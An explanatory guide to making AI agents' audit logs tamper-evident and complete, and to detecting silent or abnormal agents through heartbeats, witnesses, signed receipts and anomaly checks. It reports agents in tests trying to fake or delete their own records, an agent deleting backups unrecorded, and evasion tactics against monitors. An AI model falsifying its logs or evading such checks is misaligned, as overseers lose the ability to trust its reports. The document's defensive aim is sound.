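A report that passes all seven checks can still be false, even if it names a source. Farley explains that the signer controls every word of a record, including the name of any authority it cites. If the alert reads "disk full, confirmed by the storage system", the administrator has independent confirmation only if the storage system also signed the statement with a key that the backup agent's signer doesn't control.

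## Audit records that reveal tampering and gaps

Signatures and sequence numbers protect an audit record against everyone except the people who hold the signing key. Suppose a vendor runs both a hospital's backup agent and its signer. One night the disk fills up during a backup, so the agent deletes the latest copy of the pharmacy database to make room, but the second attempt also fails. Months later a patient's file is missing, and an inspector asks for that night's records. The vendor can replace the record of the deletion with a harmless one that has the same number and sign it, and every signature in the log will be valid.

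### Four records in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each record contains a fingerprint of the record before it. If *c*ᵢ is the content of record *i*, the record and its fingerprint are

*r*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁) and *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ).

The first record has no earlier fingerprint. The table shows that night's four records about the pharmacy, with invented four-character fingerprints (a real SHA-256 fingerprint has 64 characters).

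| Record | Content | Fingerprint of the record before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13:58, ran the pharmacy backup, disk full | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14:30, deleted last night's pharmacy copy | 7c1e | e05a |
| 3 | 02:14:52, ran the pharmacy backup again, disk full | e05a | 19b4 |
| 4 | 02:15:10, ended the pharmacy job without a new copy | 19b4 | d3f2 |

If the vendor changes "deleted" to "checked" in record 2, that record's fingerprint changes from e05a to, say, 4b90. Record 3 still contains e05a, so anyone who recomputes the fingerprints finds the mismatch and knows where the chain breaks.

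If the vendor deletes record 4, nobody can tell from the other three that it ever existed. Their fingerprints still match.

The vendor can also rebuild the chain. It edits record 2, puts 4b90 into record 3, computes record 3's new fingerprint, puts that into record 4, and signs all three records again. The result is a consistent chain with valid signatures. An outsider couldn't do this without the key, but the vendor can do it with a short script, even if the log has a million records.

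Formats differ in what they hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) converts the previous record to the canonical form of RFC 8785 before hashing it. Sahu hashes the exact bytes of the previous line, including its signature and any extra fields. If the hospital adds an unsigned "urgency" field, changing that field later breaks Sahu's chain even though the record's signature still matches. But a database that reformats the text also breaks the chain.

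Sometimes the hospital has to delete a record for a legitimate reason, such as a patient's request under privacy law. Sharif replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's fingerprint, so that verifiers can accept the break. The tombstone gives the reason and time of the deletion but not who ordered it. The hospital should add a signed order, because otherwise the vendor could use a tombstone to delete record 2.

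### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey found a way to stop an intruder from rebuilding a chain in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In a simplified version of their scheme, the signer starts with a secret key *k*₁, and a trusted computer elsewhere keeps a copy. For each record, the signer computes a message authentication code over the fingerprint, derives the next key and erases the old one:

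*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ) and *k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ).

An intruder who takes over the signer after record 4 finds only *k*₅. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or compute valid codes for an edited record 2. The trusted computer derives all the keys from *k*₁ and checks every code.

This property, called forward security, protects only records written before the break-in. The intruder can write anything from record 5 on. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

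The intruder can also delete record 4 so the log ends at record 3, as if the agent had crashed. Sharif recommends ending every session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a fingerprint of the whole session. If the closing record is missing, the inspector at least knows that something went wrong.

Forward security is less useful against the vendor, which could have kept a copy of the first key, *k*₁. The hospital would have to choose that key itself and be sure that the vendor's signer erases each key after use.

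### Merkle trees

Long chains are slow to check. To prove that record 2 belongs to a chain that ends in d3f2, the hospital has to hand over every later record, which could mean a year's worth. Crosby and Wallach describe a more efficient structure in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For the four pharmacy records, the steps are

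*n*₁₋₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *n*₃₋₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄) and *R*₄ = H(*n*₁₋₂, *n*₃₋₄).

An *inclusion proof* shows that one record is in the log. The inspector receives record 2 and computes *h*₂. The hospital gives her *h*₁ and *n*₃₋₄, which she uses with *h*₂ to compute the root. If her result equals the *R*₄ she already has from a source she trusts, record 2 is genuine, and she hasn't had to see the other records. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million records, it needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

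A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier check. Once the log has eight records, its root is *R*₈ = H(*R*₄, *n*₅₋₈), where *n*₅₋₈ combines the four new records. The hospital sends *n*₅₋₈, and the inspector hashes it with the *R*₄ she kept. If she gets *R*₈, nobody has changed the first four records. Proofs for some log lengths require a few more values.

Both proofs work only if the vendor can't replace the root. If the inspector gets *R*₄ from the vendor on the day of the inspection, the vendor can build a new tree from altered records as easily as it could build a new chain.

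### A witness that the vendor doesn't control

A witness is an independent party that regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Suppose it stored "four records, d3f2" at 02:16. If the vendor then deletes record 4, the count no longer matches the one the witness stored, and if the vendor rebuilds the chain, the chain ends in a fingerprint other than d3f2.

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package for agents. It explains that the witness has to be independent because a company that acts as its own witness proves the log's integrity to itself but not to its customers.

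The witness can't protect records written since it last stored a fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness and store one fingerprint there for each batch of records. With 100 records per batch and one record per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of records. They estimate that 100,000 records would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine measured amounts of computation with assumed fees and exchange rates.

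Most organisations don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on a neutral witness in advance. The hospital and its vendor can name a timestamping service or a public log in their contract, which may be cheaper and simpler.

A timestamp alone doesn't rule out two versions of the same log. The vendor could get one version timestamped for the hospital and another for the inspector, and each would be internally consistent. Witnesses can prevent this by checking that each new root extends the previous one before they sign it. In *NovaFabric*, several independent witnesses sign every checkpoint of the log.

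Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial records at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions everywhere except at the final record. Merkle trees revealed them there too, because the system had stored the fingerprints of each finished batch. An intruder who can also delete the final batch could still cut off the end of the log undetected unless there is a copy elsewhere. Only the blockchain revealed a second version of the log, which it did at all ten positions.

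The next table shows how these protections apply to the four pharmacy records if an intruder takes over the signer and the log after record 4 and after the witness has stored the count and fingerprint.

| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain with forward-secure keys | Chain with a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder edits record 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The intruder deletes record 4 | Not detected | Detected only if the log continues or lacks an expected closing record | Detected |
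| The intruder edits record 2 and rebuilds the chain | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| The agent deleted a second copy and never recorded it | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

### Integrity without completeness

The last row describes a failure of completeness. Sahu notes that a valid chain can support the claim that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but not that the log contains everything the agent did. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. If an action bypasses their recorder, the log contains no trace of it.

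*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines *non-repudiation* for agents to include completeness, although the term sometimes refers to integrity alone. Once someone has decided which actions matter, such as tool calls and file writes, the log must have an entry for each one, recording the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. The paper deliberately leaves open how to achieve this.

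Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and chains can't show that a log is complete if they cover only the records submitted by the audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it. Zhao assumes that this party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent parties accurately record what they see. An auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

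A log that records no unapproved deletions can't establish whether the claim "In March, the agent deleted no backup copies without approval" is true. If the agent deleted one copy without approval and didn't record it, the log would be identical to the one produced if the claim were true, with the same signatures, chain and fingerprint at the witness. An auditor who sees only these records has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the deletion happened and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

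The claim that every deletion was approved is easier to disprove than to support. An auditor can disprove it with one authentic record of a deletion and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that deletion. To support it, the auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any unapproved deletion.

Zhao's main example is a fictional law-office agent that emails documents. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It records three emails with attachments, but the office's mail gateway delivered four. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

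The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its premise that the agent can act without changing any independent record. A designer can try to make that premise false by forcing every deletion through a gateway that records it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running such a gateway on attested hardware, but they haven't built this, and it would still miss actions that reach the backups by another route. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real logs either, and real gateways can lose records.

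### A second log outside the runtime

In tests, agents that could write to their own records have tried to fake, edit or delete them, with limited success (Brömme 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). The runtime can also write a false log without the agent's help. Zhao cites an experiment on this by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*.

Researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a runtime for coding agents, and made aider record 28 runs falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, and would have in any number of them, because the program that wrote the false records also computed their hashes.

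Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, which the runtime couldn't write to. It recorded every request to the model and every reply, every process the runtime started, and every file that changed. They then checked each log for entries missing from the other. The runtime had omitted any entry that appeared only in the second log, and had invented or changed any entry that appeared only in its own. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs.

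This was an easy test, since the researchers had planted the faults themselves. For a harder test, they fixed all the rules in advance and collected 84 new logs from three runtimes. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. On another set of logs in five formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when using the exceptions the researchers had defined beforehand, but only one after they added more exceptions.

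The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write 100 false entries that would escape detection. The original check missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. Halfway through, they changed one line of the check so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the new check caught all 50 remaining attempts.

A runtime that falsifies the log could also falsify what the model sees. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues placed a program between the tests and the runtime to change "failed" to "passed". The model repeated the false result, so the record of its messages did not reveal the change. But the outside log also contained the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. The hospital could use exit codes to check whether its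 backup tool really reported success.

Logs also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, another widely used runtime, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This, or a similar problem with invalid tool calls, happened in 19 of 28 runs. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the second log.

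Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Three people read each of 115 altered logs, and the majority noticed the alteration in 37% of them. They also flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. Dai and colleagues separately audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

The experiments covered five runtimes and tasks of at most seven minutes, so an overnight backup might present other problems. Whoever controls both logs can falsify both. Since the vendor runs the agent, the hospital should run the second log. The model provider's records may offer a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside log exactly.

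A second log creates privacy risks, especially if it stores every message in full. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields an auditor needs and limiting access and storage time.

### Receipts signed by both sides

The systems that an agent acts on can also keep an independent record. In a two-sided receipt, the agent's side signs the request and the affected system signs what it did in response. When the agent asks the hospital's storage system to delete last night's copy, its signer signs the request *m*. The storage system deletes the copy and then signs the request, the first signature and the result:

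*s*_A = Sign(*sk*_A, *m*) and *s*_S = Sign(*sk*_S, (*m*, *s*_A, *result*)).

Each side keeps the receipt, so the hospital still has it if the vendor removes the deletion from its own log. The vendor can't claim that the storage system deleted the copy on its own, because only the vendor's signer could have made *s*_A, and the hospital can't deny that its storage system received the request.

Two designs from 2026 come close to this. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs first, and then a service that enforces the organisation's rules signs both the agent's signature and the decision. That service is not the affected system, so the hospital could prove that it had allowed the deletion, but not that the storage system had carried it out.

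In *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service that an agent calls is the sole signer of its receipt. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log with independent witnesses. The owner can look up the receipts there without the agent's help. The agent can't withhold them to hide its actions, because it never handles them.

Receipts only cover services that agree to issue them. If the agent deletes a file on its own machine, there is no second party to sign a receipt. A dishonest service could also carry out a request and then refuse to sign. And if the hospital runs both the agent and the storage system, a two-sided receipt proves little to an outsider, because the hospital holds both signing keys.

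### Five formats and systems compared

Developers have published many competing proposals for agents' audit records. The table compares five from 2026.

| Format or system | Who writes the records | Who signs | Outside witness | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail, by Sharif | The agent or, preferably, a separate component | Optional, ideally the separate component | Optional timestamps | Nothing |
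| Agent Action Receipts, by Sahu | A program beside the agent that enforces its rules | The same program signs every record | None required | Nothing, though four programs can verify the format |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The recorder's side signs one blockchain entry per batch | A public blockchain | Detection of tampering, speed, cost and ease of searching |
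| *NovaFabric* | Software in the agent's process or a proxy | A collector, outside the agent's process | A timestamping service and witnesses for its log | Detection of tampering, completeness and speed |
| Halo-record, as Zorz describes it | A package inside the agent | No signature needed to check the chain | Optional, with a paid service planned | No results reported |

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The Agent Flight Recorder used about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per record. Its main tests used artificial records, but a small check on 38 real agent actions showed a similar pattern.

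Incomplete records are a bigger problem. *NovaFabric* recorded every expected call to a model or tool server, but on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence its ten test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. When its storage is full, it also drops records rather than slow the agent down. This keeps the backups running, but the missing records may come from the busiest part of an incident.

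For high-risk systems, Sharif's format requires the recorder to write one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another afterwards, which can make some gaps visible. If the log shows that the agent received permission to delete a copy but contains no result, the inspector knows that a record is missing. The format doesn't reveal actions that bypass the recorder, because neither record is written.

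Sharif's and Sahu's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which the IETF has not endorsed and which expire after six months. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft means only that Sharif hopes it will become a standard. Sahu lists seven other drafts for similar records, and software for one format often can't verify records in another. For example, Sharif's and Sahu's formats compute the link between records differently.

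The AIMS draft, which is backed by an IETF working group, requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient. A record that meets the minimum could show that the hospital's agent deleted a copy, but not which one.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it also doesn't require hash chains, signatures or a blockchain. The quoted wording doesn't rule out an ordinary log file that an administrator can edit.

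The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Many vendor pages and Sharif's draft still give the original date of August 2026, although the draft is dated 19 August, six weeks after the EU adopted the change.

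Whether Article 12 applies to an agent depends on what the agent does. The hospital's backup agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first would be. Two standards may give more detail on logging. In late September 2026, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

### Why audits need evidence that survives

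Legal duties to keep logs have little effect if the people under investigation can easily destroy them. In National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35878 (October 2026), Gans and Holden discuss why audits deter only if evidence survives. A calculation much cruder than a full economic model shows why survival matters.

Suppose the vendor can save $50,000 by hiding failed backups, the penalty is $1 million, and inspectors audit one vendor in ten. If the evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, which is more than the vendor saves. If the vendor can destroy the evidence four times out of five, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million = $20,000, and hiding the failures becomes profitable. Inspectors would then have to audit more than one vendor in four to deter it, and no audit rate would be enough if the evidence never survived.

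A witness makes it harder to destroy records unnoticed, but it stores only a count and a fingerprint, so it can't restore them. The hospital therefore also needs a copy of the records that the vendor can't delete.

The contract could also make the vendor pay as much for missing records as for a failed backup. A vendor would then gain nothing by deleting records, but an honest vendor that lost a log while moving to new storage would pay the same penalty. Zhao treats a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, because a missing approval record doesn't prove that nobody gave approval.

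## Detecting silence and abnormal patterns in the stream of reports

Discovering a missing audit record can still be useful to an inspector months later, but the administrator has only minutes to notice a missing alert. Signatures don't help her notice it, because Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) needs a message *m*. If an attacker who controls a relay drops the 02:14 alert, the collector has nothing to verify and no failed check to report.

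The collector can detect a missing message only if it has a record of what should arrive. Alerts are unpredictable, but heartbeats follow a timetable, and both are numbered in a single sequence. If the attacker drops alert 149, sent at 02:14:07, the gap shows up 23 seconds later, when heartbeat 150 arrives at 02:14:30. The attacker can hide the gap only by dropping every later message too, and the missing heartbeats then set off an alarm before 02:16 with the settings worked out below.

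The agent should sign a "finished" message at the end of each run, because otherwise every normal ending looks like a crash. The collector also has to be monitored, because if it fails, it raises no alarms and the administrator may assume that nothing is wrong. The hospital can have the collector send heartbeats to a second computer, which calls her when they stop.

### What a heartbeat shows is running

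A heartbeat is evidence only about the components that took part in making it.

| Signal | What it shows is working | What may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The signer sends heartbeats on its own timer | The signer | The runtime, the model and the backup |
| The runtime asks the signer to sign each heartbeat | The runtime and the signer | The model, which may be stuck |
| The runtime includes the number of steps the model has completed | The model as well | The backup, if the steps achieve nothing |
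| The storage system signs the amount of data it has received | The transfer of data | The copy, which may be unusable |

The mistake in the first row is easy to make with a separate signer. The hospital put the signer on another machine to protect the key, so the signer can keep sending heartbeats after the backup server loses power. The signer should sign a heartbeat only when the runtime requests one.

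The collector can also send a challenge, a nonce that must come back in a signed reply. This works even if the signer's clock is unreliable, but the challenge has to reach the component being tested. If that is the runtime, the signer must pass it the nonce and sign only what the runtime sends back. To test the model, the runtime can also send it a short question about the current job, such as which database the agent is copying. Each question requires a model call, so the hospital would do this every few minutes at most.

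Challenges should come at random times, because with a fixed timetable an intruder could pause the model and restart it before each challenge. Suppose the intruder pauses the model for *d* minutes while the runtime keeps sending heartbeats. If the collector sends one challenge every ten minutes on average, the chance that none arrives during the pause is e^(−*d*/10), or 61% for five minutes and 5% for thirty. The time allowed for a reply also has to be short, or the intruder can restart the model after a challenge arrives and still reply in time.

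### Crashed or very slow

The theory of heartbeats comes from research on groups of computers that must keep working when some of them fail. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes failure detectors, programs that list the processes they suspect have crashed. Chandra and Toueg judge a detector by two properties. *Completeness* means that it eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and *accuracy* limits how often it suspects one that is still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

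If messages can take any length of time, no detector can guarantee that it will suspect every crashed process and never suspect a working one, because a crashed process looks the same as one that is "very slow". In practice, detectors use timeouts. Chandra and Toueg outline a detector in which every process regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If the detector suspects a process and then hears from it, it removes the process from its list of suspects and waits longer next time.

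Their model covers only processes that stop, not attackers. Someone who controls a relay could delay each heartbeat a little longer than the last until the collector waits an hour before raising an alarm, and then stop the agent. The hospital should therefore set a maximum waiting time.

In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) measure the time a detector takes to detect a crash, the time between false alarms, and the length of each false alarm. They also found a flaw in the usual method, which restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the last heartbeat before a crash is delayed, the alarm is delayed by the same amount.

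Their solution is to set the deadlines in advance. If the agent sends heartbeat *i* at time σᵢ, its deadline is

τᵢ = σᵢ + δ.

Between deadline τᵢ and the next, the collector trusts the agent only if it has received heartbeat *i* or a later one. If the agent sends a heartbeat every η, the collector detects a crash within η + δ, however slow the network is. This version needs synchronised clocks, but Chen and colleagues also describe one that doesn't.

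Fixed deadlines were meant for slow networks, but they also stop an attack. Suppose someone who controls a relay delays each heartbeat two seconds longer than the one before. The heartbeats arrive every 32 seconds, too small a change to set off a timer that restarts on each arrival. After 300 heartbeats, or about two and a half hours, the delay reaches ten minutes. The attacker can then stop the agent and deliver the stored heartbeats one at a time, each with a valid signature and an unused number. With fixed deadlines, the collector would have raised the alarm long before. Its five-minute limit for alerts would be too long for heartbeats.

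### The price of a fast alarm

Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and the collector allows five seconds for delivery and raises an alarm after three misses. If the agent crashes just after sending the 03:00:00 heartbeat, the alarm comes at 03:01:35. If it crashes just before sending the 03:00:30 heartbeat, the alarm comes at the same time, 65 seconds after the crash. In the terms used by Chen and colleagues, η is 30 seconds and δ is 65 seconds, so detection takes at most η + δ = 95 seconds.

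Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats, independently. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The organisation with 1,000 agents sends 2.88 million heartbeats a day, so it gets about three false alarms a day, or about one a year per agent. A false alarm usually ends within half a minute, when the next heartbeat arrives.

| Misses before an alarm | Longest detection time | False alarms among 1,000 agents |
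|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 seconds | About 28,500 a day |
| 2 | 65 seconds | About 285 a day |
| 3 | 95 seconds | About 3 a day |
| 4 | 125 seconds | About 1 every 35 days |

Requiring one more missed heartbeat before an alarm adds 30 seconds to the detection time and removes 99% of the false alarms. Sending heartbeats more often appears to reduce both detection time and false alarms. With a heartbeat every ten seconds and an alarm after five misses, detection would take at most 55 seconds, and a false alarm would occur about once every three years. But this calculation depends entirely on losses being independent.

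### When heartbeats are lost together

Losses of successive reports usually aren't independent. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan for a week, about ten per second. Of 5.85 million, 0.4% never arrived. If the losses had been independent, there would have been about 23,000 separate gaps, probably none of them three or more heartbeats long. Instead there were 814 gaps. At least 48 were longer than 25 heartbeats, and the longest was 1,093, or about two minutes.

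That was an intercontinental connection in 2004, and a hospital's own network should lose fewer messages. But it can still fail for two minutes when a router restarts. An outage that long blocks about four heartbeats sent every 30 seconds, or twelve sent every ten seconds, so both settings give a false alarm.

If all 1,000 agents report over the same connection, one outage sets off 1,000 false alarms within about half a minute. A single outage a month raises the average from three false alarms a day to about 36. That average is misleading, because most days still have three, while the day of the outage has about a thousand and a real crash is easy to miss among them.

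The collector can group these alarms, for example by raising one alarm about the network if 50 agents go silent within a minute. An attacker might then cause an outage to hide that they have stopped one particular agent, so when the connection returns, the collector should give every agent a minute to report and raise a separate alarm for each one that doesn't.

### A level of suspicion

A deadline gives only two answers, but the hospital may want to respond in stages. It could send a challenge when a heartbeat is slightly late and wake the administrator only when a crash is likely. The detector by Hayashibara and colleagues supports this by calculating a level of suspicion,

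φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*),

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and *P*(*t*) is the probability that the next one will take longer than that. The detector estimates this probability from recent intervals. If the collector raises an alarm at φ = 1, the chance of a mistake is about 10%. At 2 it is about 1%, and at 3 about 0.1%.

These percentages are accurate only if the estimate of *P*(*t*) is. Hayashibara and colleagues assume that intervals follow a normal distribution, which fits badly when messages get lost. With 30-second heartbeats and 1% loss, the average interval between arrivals is 30.3 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3. After 59 seconds of silence, the correct φ is 2, because one heartbeat in a hundred goes missing. The formula instead gives more than 20, which would make a mistake almost impossible. The hospital should set its thresholds from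 its own records of late and lost heartbeats.

Both methods are in everyday use. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, uses φ, and its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* page describes heartbeats sent every second, each made up of a request and a reply. Hazelcast, a system that spreads data over several computers, offers the φ method but uses a fixed deadline by default. An example in its *Failure Detector Configuration* allows 120 seconds of silence with heartbeats every five seconds, so 24 in a row must be missed before the deadline passes.

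### Five checks on signals with valid signatures

Heartbeats can arrive on time even when an attacker is sending them with a stolen key, and a manipulated agent keeps sending them as usual. The collector can still compare the signals it receives with what the agent normally sends.

| Check | Normal for the backup agent | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | About 40 tool calls an hour | 400 in an hour |
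| Timing | The pharmacy backup takes about 14 minutes | It takes two minutes |
| Order | The agent tests the new copy, then deletes the oldest | It deletes first |
| Content | The pharmacy copy is about 200 gigabytes | It is three gigabytes |
| Agreement | The storage system records a file of the same size | It records no new file |

The order check is the easiest to trust because it needs no statistics. A deletion before a successful test breaks a fixed rule, even if the agent has often done it. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system for detecting abnormal behaviour in agents, looks for these structural violations and for semantic ones, where the steps are in order but their content is wrong. One of its test cases is an agent that sorts clinic patients by urgency.

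For the other checks, the collector needs a description of normal behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a change has affected an agent, reduces each run to a few numbers, such as the share of calls that go to each tool, the number of steps and the length of the output. It does this on the reasoning that these numbers vary little between runs, even though the text is different every time. Ramil and colleagues also compare an agent's behaviour with its developer's claims. In their example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220 over a 30-day period. This could mean that someone has tampered with it, or that the server is busy.

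### Adding up small deviations

A limit on each night's value misses small, lasting changes. Suppose the pharmacy backup takes 14 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, and the collector raises an alarm below 11 minutes. An intruder who leaves some folders out of the backup might shorten it by only a minute or so, which is within the normal range for a single night.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small differences. If *x*ᵢ is the duration on night *i* and μ is the average, the running total is

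*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + (μ − *x*ᵢ) − *k*).

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total never falls below zero. The collector raises an alarm when *S*ᵢ exceeds a limit *h*. This example uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, and the intruder starts on night 3.

| Night | Duration in minutes | Added to the total | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
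| 3 | 12.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes on the sixth night of the change, although no single backup took less than 12.4 minutes. If the durations are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 nights for each database, or about once a month across all eleven.

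An intruder who knows the settings can shorten the backup by less than half a minute, and the allowance will absorb most of the difference. Updating the average automatically makes things worse, because attackers can teach a detector that their activities are normal, as Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose the collector uses the average of the last 30 nights and the intruder cuts one second per night. The backup is never more than about 16 seconds shorter than that average, yet after a year it is six minutes shorter than at the start. The hospital should therefore keep a fixed reference value that only a person can change.

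### Why each agent needs its own baseline

The collector can build a baseline for an agent only if it can identify which signals came from that agent. Suppose the backup agent averages 40 tool calls an hour with a standard deviation of 5, and the email agent averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100. If the backup agent makes 80 calls in an hour, it is eight standard deviations above its average. If both agents share a key and the collector can't separate them, it records 480 calls instead of 440, less than half a standard deviation above the combined average.

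Otsuka and colleagues point out that configuration changes alter what an agent does, so a baseline can go out of date even with separate keys. The collector should store each baseline with the fingerprint of the configuration it belongs to. After an update, the collector has to build a new baseline from little data, and those first nights are a good time for an attack. Running the new version alongside the old one for a week would give the collector something to compare.

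### Ten forgeries among a million signals

Suppose a collector receives a million signals, and ten are forgeries signed with a stolen key. A detector recognises 99% of forgeries and wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine signals. It will flag 9.9 forgeries on average and about 1,000 genuine signals, 1,010 in all. The probability that a flagged signal is forged is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

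or about 1%. If each one takes five minutes to investigate, the staff will spend 84 hours finding ten forgeries.

When judging an alarm, people tend to overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson considered a small computer network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with a 70% detection rate would still have 58% of its alarms be real, so the false alarm rate mattered far more than the detection rate.

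Cutting false alarms also helps more than raising the detection rate when forgeries are rare. If ten of a million signals are forged, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% finds an average of 0.1 more forgeries. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% reduces false alarms from 1,000 to about ten, so about half of the flagged signals are real forgeries. The collector can also add up the evidence across each agent's messages, as CUSUM does, because an attacker with a stolen key will probably send more than one.

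A better way for the hospital to detect this kind of forgery is to check each message against the signer's list of everything it has signed. This needs no statistics, because a message signed elsewhere with a stolen key won't be on the list. The list doesn't help if an intruder gets the genuine signer to sign a false report, so the hospital still needs the anomaly checks for that.

### How well detectors recognise abnormal runs

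Published tests of agents usually contain far more anomalies than ten in a million. *OpenClawBench* (2026) collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw agents using six models. Nearly one in eleven runs that reached the right result had something wrong with the process. In the part used for testing detectors, 14.8% of runs were anomalous. At that rate, about 99.4% of the flags raised by the detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms would be correct, compared with 1% for the forgeries. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a detector would be useful at the hospital.

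People also disagree about what counts as abnormal, and a detector cannot be much more reliable than the labels used to judge it. Two people who labelled 300 of these runs agreed on 92.7% of them, but because most runs were normal, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggle to distinguish abnormal agent runs from normal ones. It proposes a specialised checker that stops an agent before its next step when it detects an anomaly. For the backup agent, a false alarm from such a checker would cause a missed backup, so it would be safer to stop only deletions automatically and leave other decisions to the administrator.

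### Recognising a model by its writing

If a vendor switched an agent to a cheaper model, the agent's certificate wouldn't reveal the change, but the agent's writing might. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of eight models had written an answer, then removed clues step by step.

| Text given to the classifier | Correct answers |
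|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.4% |
| Without its first and last words and its formatting | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased by a language model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then without first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

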